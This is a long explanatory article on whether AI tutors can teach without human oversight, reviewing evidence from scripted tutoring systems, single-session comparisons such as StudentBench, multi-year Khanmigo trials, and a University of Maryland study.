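# Can AI Tutors Teach Without Human Oversight?

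## What does it mean for an AI tutor to work without human oversight?

An AI tutor is software that teaches one student at a time through dialogue. Most new ones run on a large language model, a neural network that is trained on text and produces replies word by word. Computer tutoring is much older. *Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (Kulik and Fletcher, 2016) traces the first classroom systems to the late 1960s. Usually a teacher or human tutor has some power to see what the software does and change it. This power is human oversight, and its use ranges from approving each message before the student sees it to reading a transcript the following week.

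### What happens in a tutoring session

Tutors repeat the same cycle whatever technology they use. The tutor reads the student's answer, estimates what the student has misunderstood, chooses a move (a hint, a question, a correction, an easier problem) and writes a reply. In *The Behavior of Tutoring Systems*, the computer scientist Kurt VanLehn described this cycle as two loops. The outer loop picks a task, such as an equation to solve. The inner loop runs once for each step of the student's work, giving feedback or a hint and updating the learner model, which is the system's estimate of what the student knows and needs next. The outer loop then uses that estimate to pick another task.

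VanLehn was writing about scripted tutoring systems, also called intelligent tutoring systems, whose problems, hints and rules people write in advance. In one of his examples, a student has to divide 42.45 by 2.3 and enters 18.45. The quotient is 18.4565, so the correct entry is 18.46. If the designers foresaw this mistake, the system displays a stored message about rounding to two decimal places. Otherwise, it displays a stock reply that the answer is incorrect. People wrote both messages, perhaps years before the lesson, so nobody has to approve them while it is running.

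Scripted systems can teach only a narrow range of subjects because they compare the student's steps with steps that experts have worked out beforehand. *Intelligent tutoring systems (ITS) for online learning* (VanLehn, 2012) illustrates this limit with two essay questions. If the question is "Why is the sky blue?", the system can check that the essay mentions how air absorbs and re-emits shorter wavelengths of light. But if the question is "Why are the blues popular?", it can help only with the mechanics of writing, because nobody can anticipate the steps of the argument.

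A tutor built on a large language model has no such limit. The developer supplies instructions and perhaps course materials, the model composes a new reply to whatever the student types, and the student is the first person to read it. In *Towards Responsible Development of Generative AI for Education*, an account of Google's early work on LearnLM-Tutor, Jurenka, Kunesch and colleagues (2024) reported that teachers worried about hallucinations, fluent statements that are false. The researchers also pointed out that training general models to be "helpful" can conflict with teaching, because the most helpful-looking response to a homework question is often the solution, which deprives the student of practice. The educators they interviewed wanted a tutor that holds solutions back and asks questions to find out what the student has misunderstood.

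Some designs fall between the two kinds. *AutoTutor meets Large Language Models* (2024) describes a tutor for mathematical word problems that can run with or without live calls to a language model. Its authoring process includes guardrails (rules, prompts or second programs that limit what a tutor may say), and its developers claim that the results are accurate enough to use without human validation. In their experiments, it tutored better than a version of GPT-4 that had instructions but no script. But the student was an AI simulation, so the experiments are evidence of how the software behaves, and only on word problems. They provide almost no evidence of what children learn from it.

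### How well scripted tutors taught

Researchers report effects on learning in standard deviations (SD), which measure how widely students' scores vary. Suppose a researcher assigns 200 students by coin toss, half to a tutor and half to ordinary lessons, then gives everyone the same test. The students in ordinary lessons average 60 points, with an SD of 10, and the tutored students average 64. The effect is 4 ÷ 10 = 0.4 SD, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 66th. On a test with an SD of 20, the same four points would be only 0.2 SD. This is a randomised trial because chance alone formed the groups, so earlier differences in ability or enthusiasm are unlikely to explain the gap.

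For a long time the figure to match was 2 standard deviations (SD), the benefit that the psychologist Benjamin Bloom attributed to human tutoring in 1984. Kulik and Fletcher explain that this is a poor benchmark because Bloom relied on two studies by his graduate students, both of which combined tutoring with mastery learning, in which students stay on a unit until they have mastered it. Mastery learning without tutors raised scores by 1.2 SD, and tutors added 0.8 SD.

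VanLehn's 2011 review of the experiments found that human tutoring raised scores by 0.79 SD over no tutoring. Scripted systems that respond to each step raised them by 0.76 SD, and software that checks only the final answer raised them by 0.31 SD. These averages come from different sets of experiments, so the near-tie between human tutors and step-based systems is weaker evidence than it looks. In ten direct comparisons, human tutors beat step-based systems by 0.21 SD on average, though only three of the ten differences were statistically reliable. VanLehn also found no reliable further gain from systems that discussed the reasoning behind each step, so a more talkative tutor may not teach more.

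*Intelligent Tutoring Systems and Learning Outcomes* (Ma, Adesope and colleagues, 2014) pooled 107 effects from 14,321 participants and reached a similar conclusion. Students using scripted systems scored 0.42 SD higher than students in large classes led by a teacher. They scored 0.11 SD lower than students tutored individually by a human, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Other reviews were less favourable. Kulik and Fletcher cite six acceptable evaluations of a widely used algebra system in American high schools, where the average student fell from the 50th percentile to the 49th, and a review of school mathematics that found an overall effect of about 0.05 SD. A review of college courses found the systems 0.25 SD less effective than human tutors. Kulik and Fletcher's own analysis of 50 evaluations found a median gain of 0.66 SD, but the gain depended heavily on whether the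 researchers used their own test or a standardised one. The favourable averages therefore show what scripted systems can do when the test matches the teaching, but they are a less reliable guide to the gains a school would see.

Software could come so close partly because human tutors do less than people imagine. In *What Do Human Tutors Do?*, VanLehn found that they rarely ask questions to diagnose a particular misconception, and that they mostly work through tasks from simple to hard, moving on after two or three correct answers. They are good at noticing errors and keeping students engaged, and VanLehn considers engagement arguably the most important factor in whether classroom teaching succeeds.

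### Where a person can stand

Even the scripted systems usually taught with a teacher available to help, although no person approved their messages. In VanLehn's account of the Algebra Cognitive Tutor, then the most widely used of them, classes typically spent two days a week on the software and three on group work and projects. Observers of an earlier geometry version saw students try the software's help first, then ask a neighbour, and raise a hand for the teacher if both failed.

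Being on call is one of several ways a person can supervise an AI tutor. The closest supervision is to approve each message before the student reads it, as expert tutors did in a British classroom trial of Google's LearnLM, reported in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025). Someone who watches the session live can correct a bad reply, though usually after the student has seen it. A person on call sees nothing until the student asks for help or the software hands the case over (escalation). This arrangement is weakest for the students who most need it, because students who wrongly believe they understand have no reason to ask for help. VanLehn cites a study in which 85% of the remarks that poor learners made about their own understanding were positive, compared with 54% for good learners.

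The remaining places for human oversight are outside the session. A teacher who chooses the curriculum can keep the tutor to topics it handles well. A reviewer who reads transcripts can't fix a lesson that has already happened, but can get the tutor changed before the next one. The product's designers decide how it behaves in general, without knowing any particular student. Human involvement can also vary from one student to another. *Improving Hybrid Human-AI Tutoring by Differentiating Human Tutor Roles* (Gurung, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studies tutoring in which the human tutor's role depends on what the student needs.

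An AI tutor is fully autonomous if no person approves its teaching, watches it or stands ready to interrupt it, even though people designed the tutor. By that definition, the algebra software was not fully autonomous in the classroom, but it would be if a student used it alone at home. Transcript review is harder to classify. It is a form of oversight because it lets people see what the tutor does and change it for later lessons, but the software still runs each lesson unsupervised.

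Assigning a teacher to supervise an AI tutor does not by itself ensure meaningful oversight. *Protecting and Promoting Human Agency in Education* (Viberg, Cukurova and colleagues, 2026), a report of a research workshop, lists conditions for "meaningful" oversight, one of which is that people's responsibilities match their actual capacity for control. This condition is not met if a teacher is responsible for thirty simultaneous conversations but can read only two of them.

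The best-known classification of these arrangements is in *AI Tutoring is Not a Monolith*, an August 2026 research brief from Stanford University's National Student Support Accelerator. The brief divides tutoring into four categories and rates the evidence for each.

| Category | Arrangement | Evidence, as the brief rates it |
|---|---|---|
| In-person or remote tutoring | A live tutor does all the teaching, with no AI in the session | Robust; highly effective |
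| Human tutoring with AI support | A live tutor deals with the student, and AI assists the tutor behind the scenes | Emergent; potentially as effective as human tutoring alone, or more so |
| AI tutoring with human support | The student works with the AI, while a human tutor oversees and intervenes when prompted | Emergent; results depend on implementation |
| AI-only tutoring | The student works with the AI throughout, "without direct human oversight" | Emergent; effectiveness unknown |

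In *When Does AI Help Most With Tutoring?* (Langreo, 2026), Chris Agnew, one of the brief's writers, says that people who hear "AI tutor" tend to picture a young person talking to a chatbot. The brief's categories correct that picture, but they are ordered by "relational intensity", the depth and consistency of the human connection, rather than by control. An adult who drops in every week to encourage a student adds a good deal of connection but may never see a wrong reply. The AI-only category is also very broad, covering both a graduate student with a tightly authored statistics tutor and a nine-year-old with a general chatbot.

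### The claim and its three conditions

That breadth matters for the claim that AI tutors cannot be fully autonomous in all contexts until reliability, interpretability and privacy-preserving computation advance. Reliability is how consistently a tutor is correct, safe and helpful, including in unusual cases. Interpretability is how well people can find out why the tutor did what it did. Privacy-preserving computation uses personal data without exposing it to those who run or study the system. The claim has no identified author. Viberg and colleagues come near it by discussing oversight, explainability and privacy together, but they treat these as tensions to manage and do not name them as the conditions for removing human oversight.

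The phrase "all contexts" matters because tutoring varies by subject, student age, duration, stakes and setting. It can mean twenty minutes of equation practice for an adult or three years of reading and writing for a child who studies at home. A trial in which unsupervised software teaches well shows that it can work autonomously in that context, but does not refute the general claim. Similarly, if a chatbot mishandles a distressed twelve-year-old, that is no evidence that an adult cannot safely revise calculus with it.

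The claim is also only that the three advances are necessary, so even if all three arrived, schools might still want a person for other reasons. Matthew Kraft, an economist of education at Brown University, told Langreo that AI cannot ensure high attendance, sustained tutoring or strong relationships. To refute the claim, someone would have to show that tutors could do without one of the advances everywhere, most likely because something simpler does the same job.

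An AI tutor that works without human oversight needs to be reliable because no one checks its messages before the student sees them. A supervisor who approves messages can catch errors. Without one, every error reaches a student, who is badly placed to recognise it because they are still learning. *AI2T* (2024), which describes a tutor-building system that learns explicit rules from a teacher's demonstrations, says that the behaviour machine learning produces is "rarely errorless or internally inspectable".

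If nobody watches the lessons, confidence in the tutor has to come from somewhere else, and one possible source is interpretability, meaning an understanding of why the tutor acts as it does. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) calls transparency and interpretability essential because automated decisions can affect a learner's academic path for years, and because teachers must understand a recommendation before they can adapt their teaching to it. The second reason fits supervised tutoring better than autonomous tutoring, where no teacher reads the explanation. Parents, students and investigators would still need to find out what went wrong. Participants in a workshop reported by Viberg and colleagues doubted that transparency is worth pursuing for its own sake. They said that humans are black boxes too, so transparency should serve a definite purpose,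 such as enabling oversight.

A tutor that adapts to a student over months needs a detailed record of that student's mistakes, and perhaps of much else that a child types into a chat window. This record raises privacy concerns even when no human supervises the tutor. Oversight often depends on extensive data collection, as Viberg and colleagues note, so even occasional auditors would want access to the record. The conflict between privacy and these uses of the data would ease if the tutor could learn from the record, and auditors could check the tutor, without the company or the auditors seeing the record.

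The three conditions can also conflict. *From 50% to Mastery in 3 Days* (2026) describes an attempt to build a teaching assistant for a graduate course in applied mathematics at a Chinese research university. Campus privacy policy was strict, so the team used open-weights models, which a university can run on its own machines. Keeping the data on campus reduced accuracy, because the local models that satisfied the policy frequently hallucinated and failed to solve the course's problems. The team put off evaluating any interactive tutoring until it had a system that could produce correct solutions.

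## Can an AI tutor teach as well as a person in a single session?

A single session is the easiest case for an AI tutor working alone. It lasts about an hour, someone has already chosen the subject, and the tutor does not have to persuade the student to come back next week. Direct comparisons with human tutors are also most practical here, because researchers can randomly assign students to an AI or human tutor and test everyone the same day.

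In an early study of hints rather than whole lessons, Zachary Pardos and Shreya Bhandari gave 274 people mathematics problems with hints written by ChatGPT, hints written by human tutors, or no help. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (2024) reports learning gains of 17% with ChatGPT's hints and 1.85% with no help, and no statistically significant difference between ChatGPT's hints and the human ones. This is weak evidence for the equivalence claimed in the title, because a study of 274 people split across four subject areas and three conditions can easily miss a real difference.

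### An hour of tutoring for the GRE

*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) compared whole lessons on the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), a standardised test for admission to graduate and business schools. The test's Quantitative section covers school mathematics up to a second course in algebra, and its Verbal section covers vocabulary and reading. The analysis includes 2,383 adults, 86 of whom took part once for each section.

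Each session began with a 27-question pre-test under the exam's time limits, followed by about five minutes in which students reviewed their mistakes. The researchers then randomly assigned each student to an hour with an AI tutor (2,139 sessions), an hour with a human tutor (140), or an hour of videos unrelated to the GRE (190, the control group). Afterwards, everyone answered 27 new questions without help. Former GRE question writers wrote new questions for both tests because old ones might have been in the models' training data. They made two versions of the test, and about half the students took them in the opposite order, so that an easier second test would not be mistaken for learning.

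The researchers tested thirteen AI tutors in each section, from GPT-5.5 Pro, an expensive OpenAI model, to Gemma 4 31B, a much cheaper Google model. Each received the student's complete pre-test, planned the hour, wrote practice problems with answer keys and taught by typed chat. The researchers instructed the models to teach rather than hand over answers, but left the diagnosis and teaching method to them. The tutors were fully autonomous for that hour, with no person approving their messages. The human tutors, nine in each section, had either written GRE questions professionally or tutored for the exam for at least five years. They also saw the pre-test, and taught one student at a time by video call.

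| Difference in gain (percentage points) | Quantitative | Verbal | Both sections |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI tutoring minus control | 6.86 | 5.47 | 6.15 |
| Human tutoring minus control | 6.27 | 7.52 | 7.04 |
| AI minus human tutoring | 0.88 | −2.19 | −0.58 |
| 90% interval for AI minus human | −1.80 to 3.56 | −4.31 to −0.07 | −2.18 to 1.03 |
| Margin for equivalence | ±4.14 | ±3.89 | ±4.09 |

An hour with an AI tutor was therefore worth about 6 points more than an hour of irrelevant videos, or between one and a half and two extra correct answers. Pre-test scores had a standard deviation of about 20 points, which makes the benefit roughly 0.3 SD. (The AI-human comparison adjusts for more factors than the other two, so the rows do not subtract exactly.)

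### What "equivalent" means here

An ordinary significance test assumes that two treatments are equally good and checks whether the results are too far apart for chance to explain. A small or careless study will often find no significant difference, even when the treatments do differ. An equivalence test assumes instead that the treatments differ by at least some margin that matters, and researchers need data good enough to reject a difference that large in either direction.

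Northcutt and colleagues set the margin at 0.25 SD of students' learning gains, or 4.09 percentage points for the two sections together. They calculated a 90% interval, the range of true differences reasonably compatible with their data. They used 90% because the procedure uses two one-sided tests, each with a 5% risk of error. The interval ran from −2.18 to 1.03 percentage points, well inside the margin, so they concluded that AI and human tutoring were equivalent.

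The 4.09-point margin is generous. Human tutors added 7.04 points over the control group, so an AI tutor could lose more than half of that benefit and still fall within the margin. At the unfavourable end of the interval, however, the AI tutors would be only 2.18 points behind, a loss of about 31% of the human tutors' benefit. Taken together, the AI tutors probably delivered at least two-thirds of the benefit that the expert tutors did, and quite possibly all of it.

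The researchers could not establish equivalence for the Verbal section. The interval extended past the margin and lay entirely below zero, which suggests that the human tutors did somewhat better. But the estimated gap was only about half a question out of 27, and a direct test of whether it was larger than the gap in the Quantitative section was inconclusive.

The small number of human tutors is a more technical weakness. Students who share a good tutor all tend to do well, so twenty of them provide less information than twenty students with different tutors. Because students shared tutors and some took both sections, 102 of the 140 human sessions formed a single cluster. After allowing for this, the researchers had 1.59 effective degrees of freedom, a measure of how much independent information supports an estimate. That is very little, and they acknowledge that the approximation is uncertain.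 The result still held when they left out the repeat participants, and when they left out each human tutor in turn.

The finding of equivalence depends on adjusting for students' starting scores. A simpler check that ignored those scores showed equivalence in neither section. By chance, the students with human tutors had started about five points lower than those with AI tutors. Adjusting for this imbalance is sensible because students who start lower have more room to improve.

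### How much of the gain came from tutoring

The control group improved by 7.8 points, and students with human tutors improved by 14.9. About half of the tutored students' improvement therefore did not depend on tutoring, and presumably came from having just taken a similar test and gone over their mistakes.

The study had no group that spent the hour on practice problems alone, so it is unclear how much the conversation with the tutor contributed. In the Quantitative sessions, students who solved ten more practice problems correctly gained 5.62 points more on average. This is a correlation, and keen students may both practise more and learn more. The quality of the teaching materials seems to have mattered surprisingly little. Expert tutors who compared the AI tutors' lesson plans clearly preferred some models' plans, yet the researchers detected no difference in how much students learned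 from the twelve AI tutors that taught both sections. They suspect that fast replies, and the extra practice that came with them, helped the tutors with weaker plans keep up. If so, a well-chosen problem set with an answer key might provide much of the benefit, with much less risk when students use it unsupervised.

The transcripts were not a reliable guide to good teaching either. The researchers counted six habits that research on tutoring recommends, such as asking for an explanation or inviting the student to try a problem early. Human tutors scored lowest. Only 10% of their sessions included an early invitation to try a problem, compared with at least 59% for every AI tutor. Part of the gap may come from comparing speech with typed chat, and the researchers had not checked that these habits predict learning. The result is still a reason not to judge an AI tutor by how well its conversation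 reads.

The test also matched what was taught unusually closely. Each pre-test question had a counterpart in the post-test with the same format, topic and difficulty, and every tutor had seen the pre-test. The AI tutors' instructions also stated that the goal was to raise the post-test score. As with the scripted systems in Kulik and Fletcher's review, this probably makes the gains look larger. It affects the comparison between AI and human tutors less, because the human tutors also taught from the pre-test.

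### Who was in the study, and what the tutoring cost

The participants were adults with a median age of 21, who received $50 for completing a session. Students had to finish the hour to earn the money, so the payment helped keep them in the session, as a teacher does in a classroom. The researchers also excluded 186 sessions in which students barely used the AI tutor, for example by sending fewer than three messages. Restoring nearly all of these sessions left the average almost unchanged, so the exclusions did not inflate the AI tutors' results. But an unpaid fifteen-year-old at home could quit after two messages, and the study does not show how often that would happen.

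The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the tutor from the effect of the medium. A human tutor on a video call can hear hesitation and draw on a shared screen, while the AI tutors had only typed text. The study cannot show how a human tutor would do by chat, or an AI tutor by voice. Students took the post-test immediately, so it did not measure what they remembered months later. That requires longer studies, such as a two-year trial of Khanmigo, an AI tutor from the non-profit Khan Academy.

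Handshake AI funded and ran the study, and recruited the participants through Handshake's own platform. It has released the data and code, so others can repeat the analysis. Some of the results that make good publicity deserve less weight. For example, the researchers report that the best AI tutor beat the human average in five of seven GRE topics, but they picked the best of thirteen tutors after seeing the scores, and the top of thirteen will often look good by luck.

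Even allowing for such objections, AI tutoring cost far less than human tutoring. Running Gemma 4 31B for a whole session cost less than seven cents. It was one of six AI tutors that individually passed an equivalence test against the human tutors, although the researchers did not correct for running twelve such tests. They priced human tutoring at $75 an hour, a rate one tutoring company published in 2018, and calculated that each percentage point of gain cost 918 times as much with a human tutor. Counting only the gain beyond the control group's would reduce that to roughly 840 times. The AI figure leaves out the cost of building and maintaining the software, but a student who cannot afford $75 an hour would have no tutor without the AI.

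For adults revising for a known exam, existing models were reliable enough to produce good average results without human supervision. This required no advance in interpretability. The models needed only one test and the conversation itself, rather than a long record of the student, so the privacy problem stayed small.

### Why performance with help is not learning

All these results depend on students taking the final test without help. A score earned with an AI tutor open reflects the student and the software together, so it doesn't measure learning, which is what the student can still do without the software. A tutor that supplies a step can raise the score while reducing learning, because the student doesn't practice working out that step.

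*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 839 high-school students in Turkey. Some students practised mathematics with ordinary GPT-4, some with a version that gave teacher-designed hints and withheld answers, and some without AI. All of them then sat an exam without AI. Contractor and Reyes (2026) converted the results to standard deviations in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*. Students with ordinary GPT-4 solved more practice problems than the group without AI, but scored 0.19 standard deviations lower in the exam. Students with the hint-giving version scored 0.01 standard deviations lower than the group without AI, practically no difference.

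So the guardrails removed the harm but did not make the AI tutor better than ordinary practice. Nobody had to watch the sessions to provide this protection, since teachers had designed the hints beforehand, much as the designers of scripted tutoring systems do. Anyone who judged the version without guardrails by its practice scores, which a student, parent or company sees first, would have thought it was working.

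The gap between practice and exam can be much wider. Contractor and Reyes also describe a trial in which 69 beginners aged 10 to 17 learned to program, some of them with an AI system that could write code. Those with the AI did 1.67 standard deviations better during training, but no better on an unaided test straight afterwards.

Careful design can also produce large gains. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 194 students in a Harvard physics course. Each student took one lesson in an active-learning class, where, according to KQED, students work on problems with their classmates while the lecturer gives feedback. They took another lesson at home, working through the same activities with an AI tutor called PS2 Pal. Kestin gave PS2 Pal the feedback notes he had prepared for the class and told it to make students try a problem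 before it revealed the answer.

The published abstract reports that students learned "significantly more in less time" with the AI tutor. An earlier version, *AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning*, reported that they learned more than twice as much. The study compared the tutor, PS2 Pal, with a class in which one lecturer divided attention among many students, so it does not show that PS2 Pal would match a one-on-one human tutor. Nobody supervised the students at home, but an experienced physics teacher had prepared the material in detail, which is very different from giving students a general chatbot with no guidance.

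### How these trials compare with others

Contractor and Reyes combined 14 randomised experiments in which students learned with or without AI and then took an unaided test. Some experiments lasted one session and others several weeks. Access to AI raised scores by an average of 0.19 SD, with a 95% interval from 0.08 to 0.29. This average covers only comparisons between AI and no AI, so it excludes the Harvard trial and any trial against human tutors. They cite a pooled gain of 0.29 SD from structured human tutoring programmes as a rough comparison.

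The average hides large differences in how students used the tools. In one of the 14 experiments, with 95 construction engineering undergraduates, students given an AI assistant and a structured way of questioning it scored 0.86 SD higher than those given only lecture slides. Students given the same assistant without guidance scored only 0.09 SD higher. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that steered some students towards using the same AI tool as a tutor, and in four of them the steering raised later scores. The other two give reason to doubt that a good prompt can replace a supervisor. At the Technical University of Munich, a programming tutor with built-in scaffolding taught students no more than ordinary ChatGPT did, and neither taught more than working without AI. At the University of Nottingham, written advice on using ChatGPT for learning led students to paste in fewer questions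 but did not raise their exam scores.

Contractor and Reyes also ran their own trial, with 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States. Students had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Half could use ChatGPT or any other AI tool. On an unaided test straight afterwards, the students with AI access scored 0.28 SD higher. On a second test a week later, they were still 0.21 SD ahead, although this difference fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. Some of the immediate gain may not be learning, because students with AI access were more likely to admit breaking the rules of the first test, though nobody broke the rules of the second. Excluding the students who admitted breaking the rules reduces the immediate gain to 0.15 SD.

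Students could choose how to use the AI, and the conversation logs show that most of those who used it asked it to explain things. A week later, they still scored 0.24 SD above the control group. A few had it write the essay for them. Graders rated those essays 1.50 SD above the control group's, but when the same students wrote about the topic a week later without AI, their essays scored 0.14 SD below. This contrast fits the Turkish result, but only about six students had the AI write their essays, and since they chose to do so, they might have been students who would have learned less with any tool.

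AI access raised students' scores but did not change how much they thought they knew. If students cannot tell whether a session has taught them anything, their judgement is a poor substitute for a supervisor's, and an unsupervised tutor would have to find out by testing them without giving them help.

### What the session is like for the student

Two tutoring sessions can produce the same test results but feel very different, and a student who finds the experience miserable may not return. Researchers at the University of Cambridge examined this with 149 students aged 16 to 18 at an English sixth-form college. News Anyway reported that the students worked on mathematics problems set above A-level standard in two 20-minute rounds. The researchers randomly assigned them a human tutor, the AI tutor Khanmigo Lite, or a web search engine with its AI features switched off. Both tutors were supposed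 to guide students without giving them the answers.

Afterwards, 5.8% of the students with a human tutor said they felt stressed, compared with 19.2% of those with the AI tutor and 32% of those with web search. Each group had only about fifty students, so the figures for the human and AI tutors represent roughly three and ten students, and the exact percentages deserve little weight. Students with a human tutor also rated the problems 0.39 points easier between rounds on a five-point scale, compared with 0.16 points for those with the AI tutor, which was almost the same as with web search.

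The AI tutor kept students working. Its students reported pushing themselves significantly harder than those with human tutors, and the number of questions they attempted rose slightly more between rounds, although the human-tutored group attempted the most overall. Megan Ennion, who led the study, suggested that a chatbot is worse than a teacher at reading how a student is responding to a challenge, including signs of confusion and frustration. That would explain why the AI tutor encouraged students to persevere without making the work feel easier. Research on surgical training shows a loosely similar pattern. *Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction* reviewed 40 studies and pooled the results of four, with 268 participants in total. The pooled results showed slightly better skills with AI tutoring, though with low certainty, and more mental effort unrelated to the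 task.

Extra effort may even help learning, but the Cambridge study's published figures cover only effort, stress and attempts, so they do not show which group learned more. The researchers recommend that teachers continue to oversee how students use AI tools. Their experiment had no group that combined the AI tutor with a teacher, so it cannot show how much a teacher would have reduced the stress.

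## What happens when students use AI tutors for months?

People who try an AI tutor for an hour have agreed to do so, and StudentBench paid its participants to finish. Over a school year, students have to keep coming back, and each half hour with the tutor replaces something else. A long trial can therefore disappoint because students stop using the tutor or because it displaces activities that taught them more, and an hour-long trial would reveal neither problem. The tutor may also teach badly. A better model might fix that, but it wouldn't help students who don't use the tutor.

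Each of these explanations requires different evidence. To judge the teaching, researchers have to compare students who actually use the tutor with similar students who do the same work without it. Researchers can tell from message logs alone whether students use the tutor. Displacement is the hardest to detect, because researchers need a record of what students stopped doing.

### Two years with Khanmigo

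Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, describe what they believe is the largest and longest experiment on an AI tutor in public schools. It covered 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, over two school years ending in spring 2026. Students who are behind in mathematics there attend a daily remedial session of 25 to 40 minutes, in groups of roughly four to eight led by a teacher or specialist. In each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend these sessions practising on Khan Academy. The AI tutor Khanmigo was one click away, and it gives hints and asks questions but doesn't give answers. The other grades kept their usual sessions, which in 14 of the 18 schools included some practice software without an AI tutor.

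In the first year, the grades using Khanmigo gained 0.02 SD on the district's standardised mathematics test, indistinguishable from zero. In the second year, when students practised more, they gained 0.084 SD, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. The estimate for both years combined was 0.062 SD per year, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The licence cost about $15 per student per year, which is inexpensive even for a small gain.

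In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Sal Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, focuses on a larger figure of 0.14 SD, the estimated effect of taking part for the whole second year. Students left the remedial sessions once their scores improved, but the researchers kept them in the analysis because dropping the most successful students would have biased the result. To get 0.14 SD, they scaled up the second-year effect to allow for the roughly two-fifths of the time that students had spent outside the sessions. This assumes that students kept no benefit after leaving, so 0.14 SD is too high if they kept some.

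The trial did not isolate the AI tutor's contribution to these gains, because no group used Khan Academy without Khanmigo. Oreopoulos and Low instead compared the gains with a separate, non-randomised analysis of Khan Academy without AI. That analysis estimated a benefit of 0.0047 SD for each hour of practice over a year, rising to 0.0086 SD in the classrooms that used the time best. The Tennessee estimate was 0.0072 SD per hour, so practice alone could explain it. But this estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from about zero to 0.015, so the tutor could have added nothing or doubled the benefit of an hour's practice.

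The message logs cover 563 students in the second year. Nearly all of them (96%) tried the chat, but few relied on it. The median student wrote to Khanmigo on about one practice day in three, and in 17% of the exercise sessions that included a mistake, which is when a tutor should be most useful.

The researchers also sorted the messages by type:

| What students sent to Khanmigo | Share of messages |
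|---|---|
| Bare answers to its questions, without explanation | 39.4% |
| Clicks on suggested prompts | 24.2% |
| Mathematical questions or steps of reasoning | 14.5% |
| Minimal replies such as "idk", or requests for the answer | 12.6% |
| Off-task messages, such as a request for an essay on the history of pizza | 9.3% |

Bare answers may simply reflect how often the tutor asks questions, but few students explained their thinking or asked about something they did not understand. In January 2026 Khan Academy made the chat open by itself shortly after the page loaded, and the researchers detected no change in how often students wrote to the tutor.

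Poor teaching can lead to low use, so we can't tell from the logs whether Khanmigo taught well. A student who asks for help and gets another question may not ask again. One student told Khanmigo to give the answer, saying the problem was already marked wrong and there was no point in redoing it.

A companion experiment in the same county tested the teaching more directly. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) studied more than 6,000 middle-school students during a single class. They randomly varied whether students had an AI tutor and whether they had to use it after a mistake. Students with the tutor were more likely to answer the next question correctly. On a short test a week later, the benefits were small and uncertain, and the most encouraging results came when the tutor was part of the practice routine. This is modest evidence that an AI tutor can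 help students who use it, but the experiment lasted only one class, so it did not measure the effects of months of required use.

### Children who never started

Nearly every student in Tennessee tried the tutor at least once. But 40% to 47% of students left to work independently with an AI tutor never used the platform, according to the Stanford research brief on AI tutoring, as Langreo reported.

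Langreo did not name the study behind this figure, but it is probably one that Stanford researchers published in June 2026. Stanford SCALE's *Study: Giving Kids Access to AI Tutors Doesn't Mean They'll Use Them* describes two randomised trials of an AI reading tutor with about 350 elementary-school children. Two trials would explain why the brief gives a range.

Both school districts set aside time for the tutor, during class or after school, and expected at least two 30-minute sessions a week. According to LA School Report, children averaged about two minutes a week in one district and about five in the other, or 3% to 8% of the expected time. Robinson, one of the researchers, said in Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (2026) that this did not necessarily mean AI tutoring fails: "We never really got close enough to the dosage needed to find out."

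If this is the source, the 40% to 47% figure is how often young children ignored one reading tutor. It does not measure how well AI tutors teach, and it should not be applied to adults who choose to use one. The word "independently" also needs care, because these children were in classrooms and after-school programmes, presumably with adults nearby.

### Lower grades at the University of Maryland

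At the University of Maryland, classes with access to an AI tutor received lower grades, even though most students ignored it.

Liu, Sweet and colleagues (2026) ran a trial with 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors in autumn 2025 (*The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*). They randomly chose 15 of the instructors to add an AI assistant to their classes (Barshay, 2026, *Same researcher, opposite results*). The assistant ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and used course materials the instructors had selected, according to *AI la facultate*, a Romanian news report from Playtech.

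Among sections of the same course, access lowered final grades by 0.37 SD, or 4.12 points out of 100. It lowered participation in the learning management system, the website that holds course materials and assignments, by 0.90 SD. The estimated drop in grades was larger for first-generation students. Maryland Today's *Study Suggests More Guidance Needed in Use of AI* (2026) adds that access may have reduced attendance at office hours and the time students spent meeting with instructors and classmates.

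Poor teaching by the assistant is unlikely to explain a loss this large. Only 14.63% of the students with access ever used it, and about 40% of those users did so only once. If the assistant harmed only its users, and the same share of students used it in the sections being compared, it would have had to lower each user's grade by about 28 points (4.12 ÷ 0.1463) to lower the class average by 4.12 points. A tool that many users opened only once could hardly do that. Either its presence affected students who never opened it, or the classes differed for some other reason.

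Jennifer King Rice, the university's provost and an author of the study, suggested to Maryland Today that offering the assistant may have led students to think AI was acceptable and to use other AI tools. The instructors may also have changed their teaching, for example by answering fewer questions because they expected the assistant to answer them. Both would be forms of displacement, but the published results do not show that either occurred.

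Other evidence makes the provost's suggestion more plausible. FutureEd described research on the online math program ALEKS that compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graphing problems, which are much harder to outsource. After ChatGPT appeared, students spent less and less time on word problems but about the same time on graphing problems. By late 2025, one group was spending 31% less time on word problems. The research concerns general chatbots rather than tutors, but it shows that AI can displace study even when a school doesn't provide it.

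The size of the Maryland effect is less certain than the headline suggests. Bartanen (2026) called the study important but questioned its main finding in his title, *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* The researchers randomised instructors, so the trial compared 15 people with 15 others, however many students each taught. Instructors differ in how strictly they grade and how much they use the course website, and comparing sections of the same course removes differences between subjects but not these.

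That comparison also included only 1,353 of the 2,379 students. For the full sample, Playtech reported an estimated loss of 2.88 points, which was not statistically significant at the 5% level. The drop in participation was similarly large in both samples, so it is the more consistent finding. But website activity is not the same as learning, and Playtech reported no significant difference in how much assigned work students submitted or whether they submitted it on time. A common exam, marked by people who did not know which classes had the assistant, would have helped distinguish a loss of learning from a difference in grading.

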